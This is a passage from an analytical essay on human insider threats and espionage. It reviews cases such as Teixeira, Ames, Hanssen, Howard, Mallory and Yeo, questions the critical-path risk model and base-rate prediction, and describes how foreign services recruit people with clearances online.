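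Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. Teixeira was on federal orders, so his local supervisors had to coordinate any formal discipline with a squadron in Maryland. Some witnesses said this took so long that supervisors preferred a verbal warning or an informal memo. The reporting instructions were also inconsistent, and some members of the wing mistakenly believed that telling a supervisor was enough. But the inspector general found that three people understood their duty to report and deliberately failed to do it.

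Inquiries also stopped before anyone had checked the facts. The CIA investigator who took up the report about Ames's wealth found large bank deposits, then left for a two-month training course in early 1990, and nobody continued the work. The CIA also too readily believed that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. *House Panel Sharply Rebukes CIA in Ames Case* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the House committee blamed a series of management failures.

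The FBI also missed warning signs about Robert Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, an FBI agent in Chicago, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found thousands of dollars in cash at home, and that Hanssen had talked of retiring to Poland. The supervisor did not follow up. In 1993 Hanssen broke into a superior's computer and brought him a classified document from it, saying he wanted to show how weak the system was. When technicians found password-cracking software on Hanssen's own machine in 1997, he said he had needed it to install a printer. The FBI arrested him in February 2001.

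The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that Hanssen had escaped detection because of longstanding weaknesses in the FBI's internal security, not because he was unusually clever. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, reached a similar view of the Bureau's security in 2002. Hanssen had searched the FBI's case database for signs that anyone was investigating him, and nobody was reviewing who searched for what.

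In all three cases, someone accepted an innocent explanation that could have been tested. The CIA could have examined the Colombian family's wealth more carefully, and the FBI could have asked whether installing a printer required a password cracker. Teixeira said the information he had quoted at the briefing was also available from "open sources". His superiors did not believe him, but they only ordered him again to stop. Nobody verified what he had written on the note in September, or whether he had shredded it.

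### Why coworkers do not report

Ames's colleague, Hanssen's brother-in-law and several members of Teixeira's unit all told someone about their concerns, so these cases don't support the common complaint that colleagues keep quiet. The first supervisor or office to hear the warning often failed to pass it on. Reviews are more likely to find a warning that someone gave than a suspicion that nobody mentioned, so three cases cannot show how often people speak up.

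In a 2003 PERSEREC study, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies examined what government supervisors and coworkers were willing to tell security officials. They would report conduct plainly connected to national security, such as passing a classified document to a foreigner. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts, marital trouble or emotional problems, which they regarded as private and saw no reason to connect with espionage. A follow-up study in 2005 provided a short list of behaviors that everyone should report, limited to those with a clear link to security.

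The short list is easier to defend to employees, but it leaves out most of what the critical-path model counts as concerning behavior. Angry outbursts, heavy drinking and mood changes are supposed to be useful because they appear early, but they are also the signs coworkers least want to report. By the time a colleague sees someone hiding documents, the person is probably already preparing to act or has begun.

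Reluctance is also reasonable when a report may end someone's career. The members of Teixeira's unit who knew most about his behavior feared that security officials might "overreact". By holding back, they protected a man who was leaking secrets, but a colleague who reports a friend's drinking cannot know whether the result will be treatment or dismissal. More employees might report if they expected a measured response.

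The unit's habits made it harder to tell which behavior to report. The wing encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. Some personnel believed a top secret clearance entitled them to look at anything they could find on the network. A junior technician reading intelligence reports was therefore doing something his employer had partly encouraged. On night shifts, a crew of three looked after the building with no supervisor present, and no system controlled what they printed.

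### Sanctions that provoke

An employer's response can also make matters worse. Edward Lee Howard joined the CIA in 1981, and the agency taught him about its Moscow operations to prepare him for a posting there. In 1983, polygraph tests suggested that he was hiding drug use and petty theft, and the CIA dismissed him that May.

He moved to New Mexico and took a job as an economic analyst for the state legislature. He drank heavily, and in February 1984 he fired a gun during a quarrel with strangers in Santa Fe and received probation. In September 1984 he told visiting CIA officers that he had stood outside the Soviet consulate in Washington the previous autumn and considered going in. The agency helped him pay for psychiatric care but did not tell the FBI. According to the FBI, he met the KGB in Austria that month.

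In August 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the Americans about a source who had been preparing for a posting in Moscow when the CIA dropped him. The CIA recognized Howard from the description, and the FBI put him under surveillance. On September 21 he jumped from a car his wife was driving, and she raised a dummy in the passenger seat to deceive anyone following. He reached Moscow, and the Soviet government granted him asylum in 1986. He died in Russia in 2002, still denying that he had given away important secrets. No court ever tested the evidence against him.

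The dismissal gave Howard a grievance and took away his income and his future in the agency, but he still knew what he had learned about Moscow. Ending such an employee's access removes little of the danger, and the employer no longer sees him every day. The CIA did learn in 1984 how close Howard had come to volunteering. His statement about the consulate was about as clear a warning as any agency receives, but the CIA treated it as a medical matter.

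It is harder to say that the dismissal caused the espionage. The CIA fired Howard for deception, drugs and theft, and a person with those problems may be more likely to sell secrets whether or not he keeps his job. Had the agency kept him and sent him to Moscow, he might have done more damage. Comparing fired employees with retained ones would not settle the question, because the fired ones were usually in more trouble to begin with. Howard went to the consulate about five months after he was fired, which suggests that the dismissal mattered.

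A sanction may trigger sabotage. The Insider Threat Study by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders sabotaged computer systems, mostly at private companies. In one, a company told its graphic artist that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he logged in remotely and vandalized the company's website, which he had built. He told police he did it because he was angry about the suspension.

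In another case, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer attacked the company after it fired him, but he had prepared the attack while he still had the job. Resentful of his shrinking role, he moved the company's critical software onto a single server, bullied a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes, and planted a program that would delete the software. The program ran after the company fired him for abusing his colleagues. The damage cost more than $10 million and led to about 80 layoffs.

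In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) reexamined 30 of the 49 cases and treated sanctions as a source of stress as well as a means of control. The stressful events in those cases included reprimands, demotions and restrictions on internet use. Each of the 30 saboteurs had what the researchers call an unmet expectation, such as a bonus, a promotion or the freedom to use the company's computers as he liked. A reprimand meant to correct behavior can further anger someone who believes he was entitled to that freedom.

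The riskiest response is probably one that humiliates a person and leaves him the means to retaliate. In 26% of the sabotage cases, the insider could attack after leaving because the employer had not disabled his access. One company let a hostile employee keep his email account as a paying customer after he resigned, and several weeks later he deleted its billing system. The Army made a similar mistake when it demoted Manning and planned her discharge but let her keep her access to classified records.

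### The two 80% figures

Shaw and Sellers write that 80% of offenders had already come to their organization's attention through concerning behavior, and that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. In the text they credit both figures to a 2010 study, apparently Rhiannon Weaver's unpublished manuscript, but the endnote for each is "Ibid.", which points back to Fischer's essay on why people spy.

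The 80% for concerning behavior probably comes from Keeney and colleagues. They reported that 80% of their saboteurs had drawn someone's attention beforehand with behavior that included "tardiness, truancy, arguments with coworkers, and poor job performance". Shaw and Sellers list the same first three items in the same order but replace the fourth with security violations. Weaver may have reused the data, since her manuscript analyzed a database that the same Carnegie Mellon center helped build. Either way, the figure seems to describe computer saboteurs, most of them in technical jobs, rather than spies.

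Keeney and colleagues also found that, among the saboteurs whose behavior had drawn attention, the behavior had consequences in 74% of cases. The critical-path account leaves this out. Employers had usually responded, though they had not necessarily done enough or the right thing. Only 31% of the saboteurs had a record of formal discipline, so many of the consequences were probably informal, like Teixeira's first warnings.

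The figure for dismissed employees does not match the same study. Former employees or contractors made up 59% of the 49 saboteurs, and employers had fired 48% of those, which is about 14 people, or 29% of all the saboteurs. Adding those laid off raises the share to about 33%. The largest related figure is 47%, the share of cases in which the researchers named termination as a triggering event. Moore and colleagues repeat the 59% figure.

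The larger figure may come from Weaver's manuscript, which most readers cannot check, or from a misreading of a nearby number. Keeney and colleagues found that revenge partly motivated 84% of the incidents and that 85% of the insiders held a grievance. Shaw and Sellers make at least one other such mistake. They say a study of the financial sector found that 37% of insiders planned their attacks in a noticeable way and that other people knew of the plans in 31% of cases. Those percentages, and all the more detailed ones given with them, appear in Keeney and colleagues' study, where only 8% of the organizations were in banking and finance.

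The corrected numbers still suggest that losing a job often comes before sabotage, but they are much less informative about espionage. A spy usually needs access to fresh secrets, which a dismissed employee no longer has, while a saboteur may need only a password that still works. Howard is a well-known exception because his employer had already given him secrets worth selling.

### The trouble with hindsight

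Reviewers start with a person they know is guilty and look back for warning signs. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People he told the outcome judged it more likely than people he didn't tell, and thought they would have expected it. Within days of Ames's arrest in late February 1994, the leaders of the Senate committee asked the CIA Inspector General to examine the case, so everyone who gave evidence knew what Ames had done. Colleagues who had thought he was merely lazy may have remembered him differently by then.

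Shaw and Sellers concede much of this. They say that reviews written with "20/20 hindsight" make the warnings seem obvious, and that ignoring visible clues is rarely the whole failure.

In the sabotage studies, the share of insiders found to have shown warning signs may depend partly on how much information researchers had. Moore and colleagues chose their 30 cases because the files contained enough information, and found that 97% of those insiders, about 29 people, had drawn the attention of supervisors or coworkers. Across all 49 cases the figure was 80%, or about 39 people. If the two studies counted in the same way, only about 10 of the other 19 insiders had drawn attention. Perhaps people who behave badly leave thicker files, but researchers probably also find more warning signs when they have more to read. The listed signs include poor hygiene and dress code violations, so a thorough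 file on an innocent employee might well contain a few.

Before the FBI identified Hanssen, it spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. Investigators found a map on which he had marked his jogging route and thought it showed places for leaving secret material. Some took the lack of firm evidence against him as a sign that he was exceptionally careful. The CIA put him on leave for well over a year. If Kelley had been guilty, a later review would probably have listed the map among the missed warning signs.

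Written records from before the exposure are the best protection against hindsight bias. Teixeira's supervisors wrote their memos and ordered him to stop while they still saw him as an overly curious technician, so knowledge of the leaks could not have influenced those records. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the Air Force found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the disclosures. Their failure was therefore narrower than it looks in retrospect, and consisted of not reporting conduct that they had twice forbidden.

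The inspector general's estimate that a proper report would have shortened the disclosures by several months is less certain. It assumes that security officials would have restricted Teixeira's access, which seems likely but depends on how they would have interpreted a memo about a sticky note. If they had acted on the September incident, they could have stopped him about four months before he began photographing documents.

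Reviews also influence how managers behave afterward. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). A manager who reads about that has good reason to report every oddity, and nobody orders such a review when a troubled employee leaks nothing.

A fairer test would examine some of the insider's colleagues in the same depth. The Air Force came close when its inspectors held group sessions with 199 members of Teixeira's wing. Members described following one another through secure doors, leaving classified computers unlocked and trusting coworkers without checking their need to know. Such breaches were common there, so a record of them would not have singled him out. Returning to the same intelligence after two written orders to stop was probably much rarer,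 though the inspectors did not count how many others had done it.

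## How well the model predicts who will act

A fair test of the critical-path model would mean scoring thousands of employees and checking some years later which of them had harmed their employer. Nobody seems to have published one. Lenzenweger and Shaw briefly described two pilot studies in 2022, but neither study followed ordinary employees over time to see who would offend.

### The pilot scores

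In the first pilot, people classed as "known good" scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation scored 27.0, and "known bad" cases from the archives scored 51.7. If the model were worthless, the three averages should have been about the same, so the result counts in its favor.

The gap between 14.8 and 51.7 shows that the score can separate convicted spies from innocent employees, but not that it can predict who will spy. An analyst who scores a convicted spy gives points for concerning behavior, and some of that behavior, such as secretive copying or unexplained money, may have been part of the spying, so it could not have been scored before the spying began. Some of the gap may also exist because investigators learn far more about a convicted spy than about an innocent employee.

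The averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. Suppose an agency flags everyone who scores above 33, about halfway between the two groups' averages. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the agency would wrongly flag about 3% of its good employees if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 18% if it is 20. Among 4 million people, those rates would produce roughly 140,000 and 725,000 false alarms. Lenzenweger and Shaw did not report the spread of the scores, the size of the groups, or whether the analysts knew which group each case came from.

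The middle group is the hardest to interpret. In Lenzenweger and Shaw's ideal study, it would consist of people who came under suspicion and were then cleared. The pilot instead used people referred for investigation, some of whom may have been guilty. Organizations also tend to refer people for worrying conduct, which adds points in the model, so this group was almost bound to score higher than the good employees.

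The second pilot scored individual cases several times as each person moved toward an insider act. The scores rose steadily as stressors and concerning behaviors piled up. Some traits also became easier to see, as when mistrust grew into outright paranoia. A rising score might well be a better warning than a high one, because it compares a person with his own past. But everyone in the pilot went on to commit an insider act, so it can't show how often scores rise the same way in people whose lives are getting worse but who harm nobody. A running total also tends to rise with time, because new troubles add points faster than old ones lose them.

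Lenzenweger and Shaw called their results preliminary and wrote that the model had yet to be fully validated. They had no norms, or typical scores for an organization's ordinary staff, and without these nobody can tell whether a score of 27 is unusual there. They also wanted to study people who score high and never offend, since those cases would show which questions deserve less weight. They planned to follow up with a full report of the first pilot.

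Four years later, neither that report nor a test by anyone independent of the model's developers seems to have appeared. Shaw's 2024 overview, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, gives no figures for how often the scoring tools are right. The most likely place for fuller results is the book on insider risk in which Shaw devotes a chapter to the score. Fordham University's *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk Conference*, the announcement of an event planned for November 2026, lists the risk index among its topics but mentions no validation study. More than 2,000 practitioners had taken training in the model by 2024, so its use has grown much faster than the evidence for it.

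The closest thing to an outside assessment covers only predispositions and predates the pilots. The Pentagon had asked PERSEREC whether to give psychological tests to most or all applicants. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the unclassified research and drew on interviews with nine experts on psychological assessment. PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, wrote in the preface that the model is "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". The report found solid evidence linking predispositions to insider attacks but judged large-scale screening premature, partly because good testing is expensive and applicants are likely to misrepresent themselves to get hired.

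### Learning only from the spies who got caught

Everyone in the "known bad" group got caught, as did nearly everyone whose case shaped the model. Lenzenweger and Shaw compare this to Berkson's bias in medicine, where two unrelated illnesses can seem linked among hospital patients because either one makes a person more likely to be hospitalized.

Suppose that of 100 spies, 50 drink, quarrel and break rules, and 50 are quiet and punctual. If the authorities catch 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, they will have 30 troubled spies and 10 quiet ones. A researcher who studies these 40 will conclude that three-quarters of spies are visibly troubled, when the true share is half. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the error is plausible, because conspicuous people attract attention. A checklist tested on the same 40 cases will also look more accurate than it is, since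 most of the spies it would miss have not been caught.

The model depends on people standing out. Its developers say that it is something of an anomaly-based framework and may miss someone who gives few or no clues while moving toward an attack. They also note that a charming person can break rules without anyone holding it against him. More data of the same kind would not solve this. An employer might have a better chance of finding a quiet insider by monitoring access to secrets, for example by logging who opens which files, than by watching the person.

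### Why rare events defeat good tests

Suppose the model were much better than anyone has shown, catching 90% of spies and wrongly flagging only 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that 100 of 4 million clearance holders are spies.

| | Spies | Not spies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 199,995 | 200,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 3,799,905 | 3,799,915 |
| Total | 100 | 3,999,900 | 4,000,000 |

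The test flags 90 of the 100 spies and 5% of the 3,999,900 innocent people, which is 199,995. Of the 200,085 people flagged, 0.045% are spies, or about one in 2,200. That is higher than the one in 40,000 among everyone tested, but almost everyone the test flags is innocent.

These inputs are illustrative. The cleared population is about four million, but nobody knows how many spies are in it. Herbig's database includes 67 Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015, fewer than three a year, and many of them had no clearance. The accuracy figures are invented, but the conclusion barely depends on the exact inputs. With 1,000 spies instead of 100, fewer than one in 200 of the people flagged would be a spy. With the original 100, half of those flagged would be spies only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent person in 44,000.

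Most of the people still under suspicion after a second test would be innocent. If the second test were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, it would leave 81 spies and about 10,000 innocent people, so 0.8% of the remaining suspects would be spies. But a second analyst would be looking at the same divorce and the same debts, and would probably be misled by whatever misled the first. Many innocent people also have the predispositions in the model. Lenzenweger and Shaw cite an estimate that one American in ten has a personality disorder. Even a quarter of that rate among clearance holders would mean 100,000 people.

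The test is more useful on a narrower group. If an agency tested only 2,000 people with access to its most damaging secrets, and five of them were spies, the same test would flag four or five spies and about 100 others, few enough for careful investigators to handle. Roughly one in 23 of those flagged would be a spy. All nine experts whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed favored testing more applicants, but not all. The report recommends starting with those whose jobs carry the highest risk. Shaw and Sellers's plan to score mainly employees already under scrutiny also makes sense, because the share of real offenders among them should be higher. The model may be reasonable for deciding which of twenty worrying cases to examine first even if it is hopeless for searching a whole workforce.

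Because insider attacks are rare, another approach is to predict something more common. Baweja and colleagues suggested studying counterproductive behavior at work, which happens far more often than insider attacks and may come before them. Researchers could test such predictions within a few years. But a tool that predicts absence and rudeness well may predict espionage no better than earlier tools did.

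A false alarm can also harm the person flagged, who may lose a promotion or a clearance. In the model, clumsy handling is a cause of risk, so enough wrong accusations could in principle create a few of the grievances that the search is meant to find. Lenzenweger and Shaw warn about the harm to people who score high but have no intention of acting. They want analysts to use the score only alongside other evidence from more than one source.

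### More than one route

Other researchers doubt that insiders share a single path. MAP-IT (Multiple Approach Pathway to Insider Threat), a rival framework from 2022, describes three routes to hostile insider acts. Its developers dispute Shaw and Sellers's claim that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit such acts, and think ordinary social processes can produce them.

An employee on the unintentional route is basically committed but ignores a rule out of haste or habit, or falls for a trick. People on the ambivalent route have divided loyalties, such as someone who likes the work but feels that the organization has betrayed its values. A person on the intentional route sets out to help himself, hurt the organization, or help an outside group. People can move from one route to another, often because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that their conduct and beliefs do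 not match. A man who passes on a document for money while thinking himself loyal can relieve the discomfort by stopping, or by deciding that his employer never deserved his loyalty.

The ambivalent route is the most useful addition. MAP-IT's developers place Reality Winner there, a National Security Agency contractor who pleaded guilty to leaking a classified report about Russian interference in the 2016 election. She had wanted more fulfilling work abroad and not gotten it, and she had filed a complaint because the televisions at work always showed Fox News. The critical-path model would count these as a career setback and a sign of disgruntlement. MAP-IT's developers instead see someone whose political values had come into conflict with her job. Their view suggests that an employer might have kept her loyalty by dealing with the complaint.

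MAP-IT is even further than the critical-path model from being able to predict who will act. Its developers describe their risk factors as hypothetical and publish no scores. They admit that confidently assigning anyone to a route would require measurements made at the time, which do not exist. They suggest that Edward Snowden, who took a vast number of documents from the NSA, began as ambivalent and later moved toward the intentional route. A framework that lets a person change categories can fit almost any life story. The critical-path model has had a similar weakness since its developers loosened its sequence in 2022.

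MAP-IT suggests one way to avoid the base-rate problem. An agency could look for the workplaces where trouble is most likely, such as a unit with widespread resentment and lax security, even if it cannot predict which person there will act. It could then improve the unit without accusing anyone.

*Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (Whitty, 2018) found several routes to insider attacks by examining 99 cases in the United Kingdom. Whitty interviewed investigators, security and personnel staff, line managers, police and coworkers who had known the insider. Besides the familiar disgruntled employee, she identified types such as the show-off, the addict and the career criminal. The career criminal fits the critical path especially poorly, because if he took the job in order to steal, no later crisis is needed to explain the theft. Project Slammer's spies, by contrast, had almost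 never thought of espionage before they reached a position of trust.

Whitty's 99 cases cover insider attacks in general, so the mix of types among spies could be quite different. Her witnesses also knew how each case had ended, and the study has the same selection problem, since it includes only discovered attacks. Whitty recommends that employers monitor changes in behavior and keep closing off opportunities. Closing off opportunities doesn't require predicting who will act, because the same controls can stop different types of insider, such as show-offs and addicts.

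### Two people who acted from conviction

The critical-path model most naturally fits people who are unhappy, and it is less clear how well it predicts who will act out of conviction. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, had worked for Cuban intelligence since the mid-1980s when the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She was sentenced to 25 years in prison in 2002. She told the court that she had obeyed her conscience "rather than the law" because she considered American policy toward Cuba cruel and unfair. She took no money apart from some expenses. By most accounts, a fellow graduate student introduced her to the Cubans, so she was a willing recruit, and her case is only indirect evidence about volunteers.

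Debt, divorce and dismissal play no part in the usual accounts of why Ana Montes began spying for Cuba. In 1996 a colleague acted on a gut feeling and told a security official that she might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he returned to the matter only four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The colleague had sensed her sympathies, which a score based on debts, quarrels and drinking would have given little weight.

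Nathan Laatsch did volunteer. In his first email, he said he did not share the Trump administration's values and was willing to pass on material he could reach, according to court documents reported in Belmore (2026), *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*. His reply to the undercover agent did not sound panicked. Tickle the Wire's *DIA Employee Accused of Trying to Share Classified Material with Foreign Government* quotes him as writing that "despite the risks, the calculus has not changed". He said he had thought about it a great deal before contacting anyone, and that it would be wrong to do nothing in his position.

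This fits poorly with the idea that a crisis narrows a person's attention until he can't see the consequences, but it doesn't refute it. People also describe rash decisions as careful ones, and he was writing to someone he wanted to impress. He also asked for citizenship a week after leaving the first thumb drive, because he did not expect conditions in the United States to improve. Nobody outside the case can say whether his principles or his wish to emigrate came first.

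He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, to one count that carries a maximum of life in prison. Sentencing is set for January 27, 2027. The government has described the country only as friendly. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, reports that The Washington Post identified it as Germany.

Shaw and Lenzenweger respond to such cases by saying that they have rarely found someone driven by ideology or greed who had not also become disgruntled at work, "especially if one looks beyond more obvious factors". Disgruntlement easily fits Laatsch, who objected to the government that employed him. But the qualification weakens the claim, because someone looking back will usually find a grievance. Millions of other Americans, presumably including some with clearances, disliked the same administration. An agency that treated their politics as a warning sign would flag people for their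 opinions and gain almost nothing in accuracy. Wilder's model avoids the problem by leaving out people who act from conscience, which may be more honest.

### What continuous vetting can see

The US government's main system for spotting problems among clearance holders is continuous vetting, which does not use the critical-path score. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records throughout a cleared person's time in the job. When an alert comes up, staff check whether it is valid and concerns the right person, then decide whether to investigate.

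Continuous vetting is an improvement for troubles that leave a record. It might have alerted the NSA to Ronald Pelton's bankruptcy soon after he filed, while he was still an employee whom the agency could have reassured. Agencies can now learn of a drunk-driving arrest without waiting years for the next review. The purpose is also more modest than catching spies, since an alert prompts a review of whether someone should keep a clearance, and a debt or an arrest can be enough to decide that.

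Like other tests for something rare, the system would produce mostly false alarms if used to detect spies. If it flagged only 1% of 4 million people in a year, officials would have 40,000 alerts to examine. Even if those included all 100 of the hypothetical spies, 399 of every 400 alerts would be about someone else.

Many of the crises Herbig's coders counted, such as an affair or a friend's death, would not appear in these records, and neither would a conviction that the government has gone wrong. Montes could have kept a clean credit history for the sixteen years she spent memorizing documents at her desk and typing them up at home.

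Laatsch's work in the Insider Threat Division included monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted to. His handwritten notes left less of a computer trail than printing or downloading would have. The FBI began its operation after it received a tip that someone had offered classified information to a foreign government, so he had already volunteered before anyone is known to have suspected him.

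## How foreign intelligence services find people in difficulty online

Nathan Laatsch and Ronald Pelton each had to find a foreign government that would take his secrets. In Pelton's day, a foreign service that wanted to find people in his position might have had to search bankruptcy files, as the Washington Post's reporters did. Today many people who have held sensitive government jobs publish their career history online, and some add that they need work. This makes it much easier to search from another country for people who have access and may be open to an approach, which intelligence services call spotting.

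### What a service can see

A profile on a professional networking site shows where someone worked and on what. It may also mention a security clearance, which helps people get jobs with defense contractors. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned employees in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025) to be careful about posting such details, especially clearances.

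Job loss is often just as visible. In April 2025 the US Coast Guard told its workforce that agents from China, Russia and other countries were targeting recently fired probationary workers and people with clearances, according to ABC News' *US adversaries attempting to recruit laid-off government workers as spies* (2025). An extract reprinted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2025) describes an agent who was instructed to create a company profile on LinkedIn, post a job and track federal employees who had marked themselves "open for work". A person who lists a clearance and adds that label reveals both access and need on one page, so an agent doesn't have to infer the need from his writing.

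There is less evidence that services search for public complaints. The Coast Guard named Reddit and TikTok among the places where foreign officers look for sources, and people complain about their employers there, but the published extracts do not mention complaints. The US Army warned in 2024 that foreign agents used Reddit and Discord to ask soldiers for their opinions on topics like Taiwan and Ukraine, and that the questions could become more sensitive over time.

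### From the advertisement to the request

On June 3, 2026, the security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) described the usual online recruitment sequence in *Safeguarding Our Secrets* and attributed it to China's military intelligence services. A recruiter who claims to represent a consultancy or think tank outside China advertises for foreign policy or defense analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. He ranks the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online, and the recruiter may ask about the applicant's government contacts or, if the applicant is in the military, their unit.

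The candidate then writes a trial report on a topic such as China's trade or its relations with another country. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information for the next one, and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging service. Each report earns the candidate from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, often paid from the account of someone he has never met.

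The recruiter learns from the harmless report what the candidate knows and how well he writes. Being paid for it also makes the job seem real. When the sensitive request comes, a candidate who refuses gives up an income he may have begun to rely on. If he reports the request, he has to explain the work he has already done.

A week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 websites of supposed consulting firms. According to the Justice Department, the people behind the sites began creating them in November 2023, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They asked recruits to sign contracts and confidentiality agreements, and pressed them for "insider" information. They denied that any foreign government was involved. The Chinese embassy in London called the Five Eyes accusations "entirely fabricated", as Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence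 agency* (2026) reported.

### Kevin Mallory

Kevin Mallory spoke Mandarin and had spent about 20 years in US intelligence, including time as a CIA case officer. He left in 2012 and ran a consulting business from home. *How a $230,000 debt and a LinkedIn message led an ex-CIA officer* (Dilanian, 2019) cites court records showing that he had no steady job after that. In January 2017 he was $12,205 behind on his mortgage and owed more than $200,000 on a home equity line of credit. He also had $30,000 in credit card debt, according to Courthouse News.

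In February 2017, a man presenting himself as a Chinese business recruiter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn about consulting work. He put Mallory in touch with Michael Yang, who claimed to work for a think tank in Shanghai. The FBI believed that the city's state security bureau used the think tank's staff to spot and assess possible sources, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017), an FBI agent's affidavit. Mallory said that he wrote two short, unclassified papers on US policy for his Chinese contacts. He received $10,000 on a trip to Shanghai in March and $15,000 on another in April. His contacts also encouraged him to get a US government job, which he was already trying to do.

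Mallory told investigators that he realized during the March meetings that the men were intelligence officers. He probably suspected it sooner. Before the trip he asked Yang to have a phone ready for him in a sealed and initialed envelope inside a second envelope, so he could tell if anyone had tampered with it. The day before he flew, he scanned nine pages of documents, which he then emailed to Yang as "examples". They were unclassified, but a former director of operations at the Defense Intelligence Agency said sending them was consistent with a potential source showing a suspected intelligence officer what he could get. These details come from *US v. Kevin Mallory* (2022), the Fourth Circuit opinion that upheld his conviction.

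Mallory's clearance had ended more than four years earlier, but he had taken some classified documents home when he left, according to the trial court's opinion in *United States v. Mallory* (2018). In May 2017 he sent Yang at least two of them over an encrypted phone that Yang had given him. One contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. By then, customs officers in Chicago had found $16,500 in his bags, and he was giving the CIA and the FBI a partial account of his contacts. The FBI arrested him that June, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

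A LinkedIn profile does not show a mortgage balance, so the recruiter probably learned of Mallory's debts later, if at all. Mallory's career alone made him attractive to the recruiter, but his debts help explain why he answered and why he continued. The $25,000 would have covered his mortgage arrears twice over, but it was about a tenth of what he owed.

### Dickson Yeo

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, worked for Chinese intelligence. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, people claiming to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. They wanted nonpublic information, which they called "scuttlebutt", at first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. He agreed to this account in the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which accompanied his July 2020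 guilty plea.

In 2018 an operative told Yeo to set up a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the name of a prominent American firm and received more than 400 résumés. He told investigators that 90% came from US military and government personnel with clearances, and he passed the most interesting ones to an operative. He also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested valuable access. Once he had contacted a few, the site's ordinary feature for suggesting professional contacts showed him more, and he checked the new names almost every day.

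Yeo's handlers' guidance on recruiting included "asking whether the targets were dissatisfied with work, were having financial troubles". They also wanted to know whether the targets had children to support and got on well with Yeo. It is unclear from the quoted sentence whether the handlers asked Yeo these questions or wanted him to ask the targets. The question about rapport makes sense only if put to Yeo, so the handlers were probably assessing people he had already found. Either way, the guidance was about how to recruit a person, and Yeo began his search for names by looking for people with access.

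The plea statement describes three recruits as examples, all of whom had confided in Yeo about their troubles. A civilian working on the Air Force's F-35B program had financial problems. An Army officer at the Pentagon, who had answered the fake advertisement, said that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him. Yeo paid the officer at least $2,000, through his wife's bank account, for a report on how the US withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. A State Department employee, who was short of money and unhappy at work, received $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a member of the cabinet.

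That employee then worried that he would lose his pension if his department found out about the report, so he now had a strong reason not to tell anyone. David Charney's "morning after", when a spy realizes that he cannot undo what he has done, may therefore come well before anyone asks for a classified document.

Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019, planning to reveal to the Army officer who he was working for and ask the officer for classified information. The authorities arrested him after he landed. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

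All three recruits were troubled, but this is weaker evidence that distress matters than it seems, because Yeo had been advised to ask about trouble, and people who are asked often have some to report. The statement does not describe anyone who had money problems and turned him down, or anyone who was content and wrote a report anyway.

### Advertising to people who had lost their jobs

Early in 2025 the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. By May, about 134,000 workers had been laid off or taken buyouts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Japan Times (2025) reported in March that a network of fake consulting and headhunting firms was trying to recruit former government employees and AI researchers. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, had uncovered the network.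 FDD (2025) traced it to five companies. One appeared to be an internet services business in China, and the other four posed as consultants or headhunters in the United States, Singapore and Japan.

One of the network's Craigslist advertisements was headed "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off US Government Employees", as Lyons reported for the technology site The Register. It sympathized with readers about how hard a career change can be. This is the clearest public sign that someone was targeting people because they were in difficulty.

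The method is older than the layoffs, though. Researchers at the foundation also found a second suspected network, dating back to 2021, that included a firm offering $8,500 a month or more for a remote policy analyst, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). New Zealand's security service, the NZSIS, had warned the public about such approaches in 2024, according to its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*. The layoffs probably gave the recruiters a larger audience and a new sales pitch.

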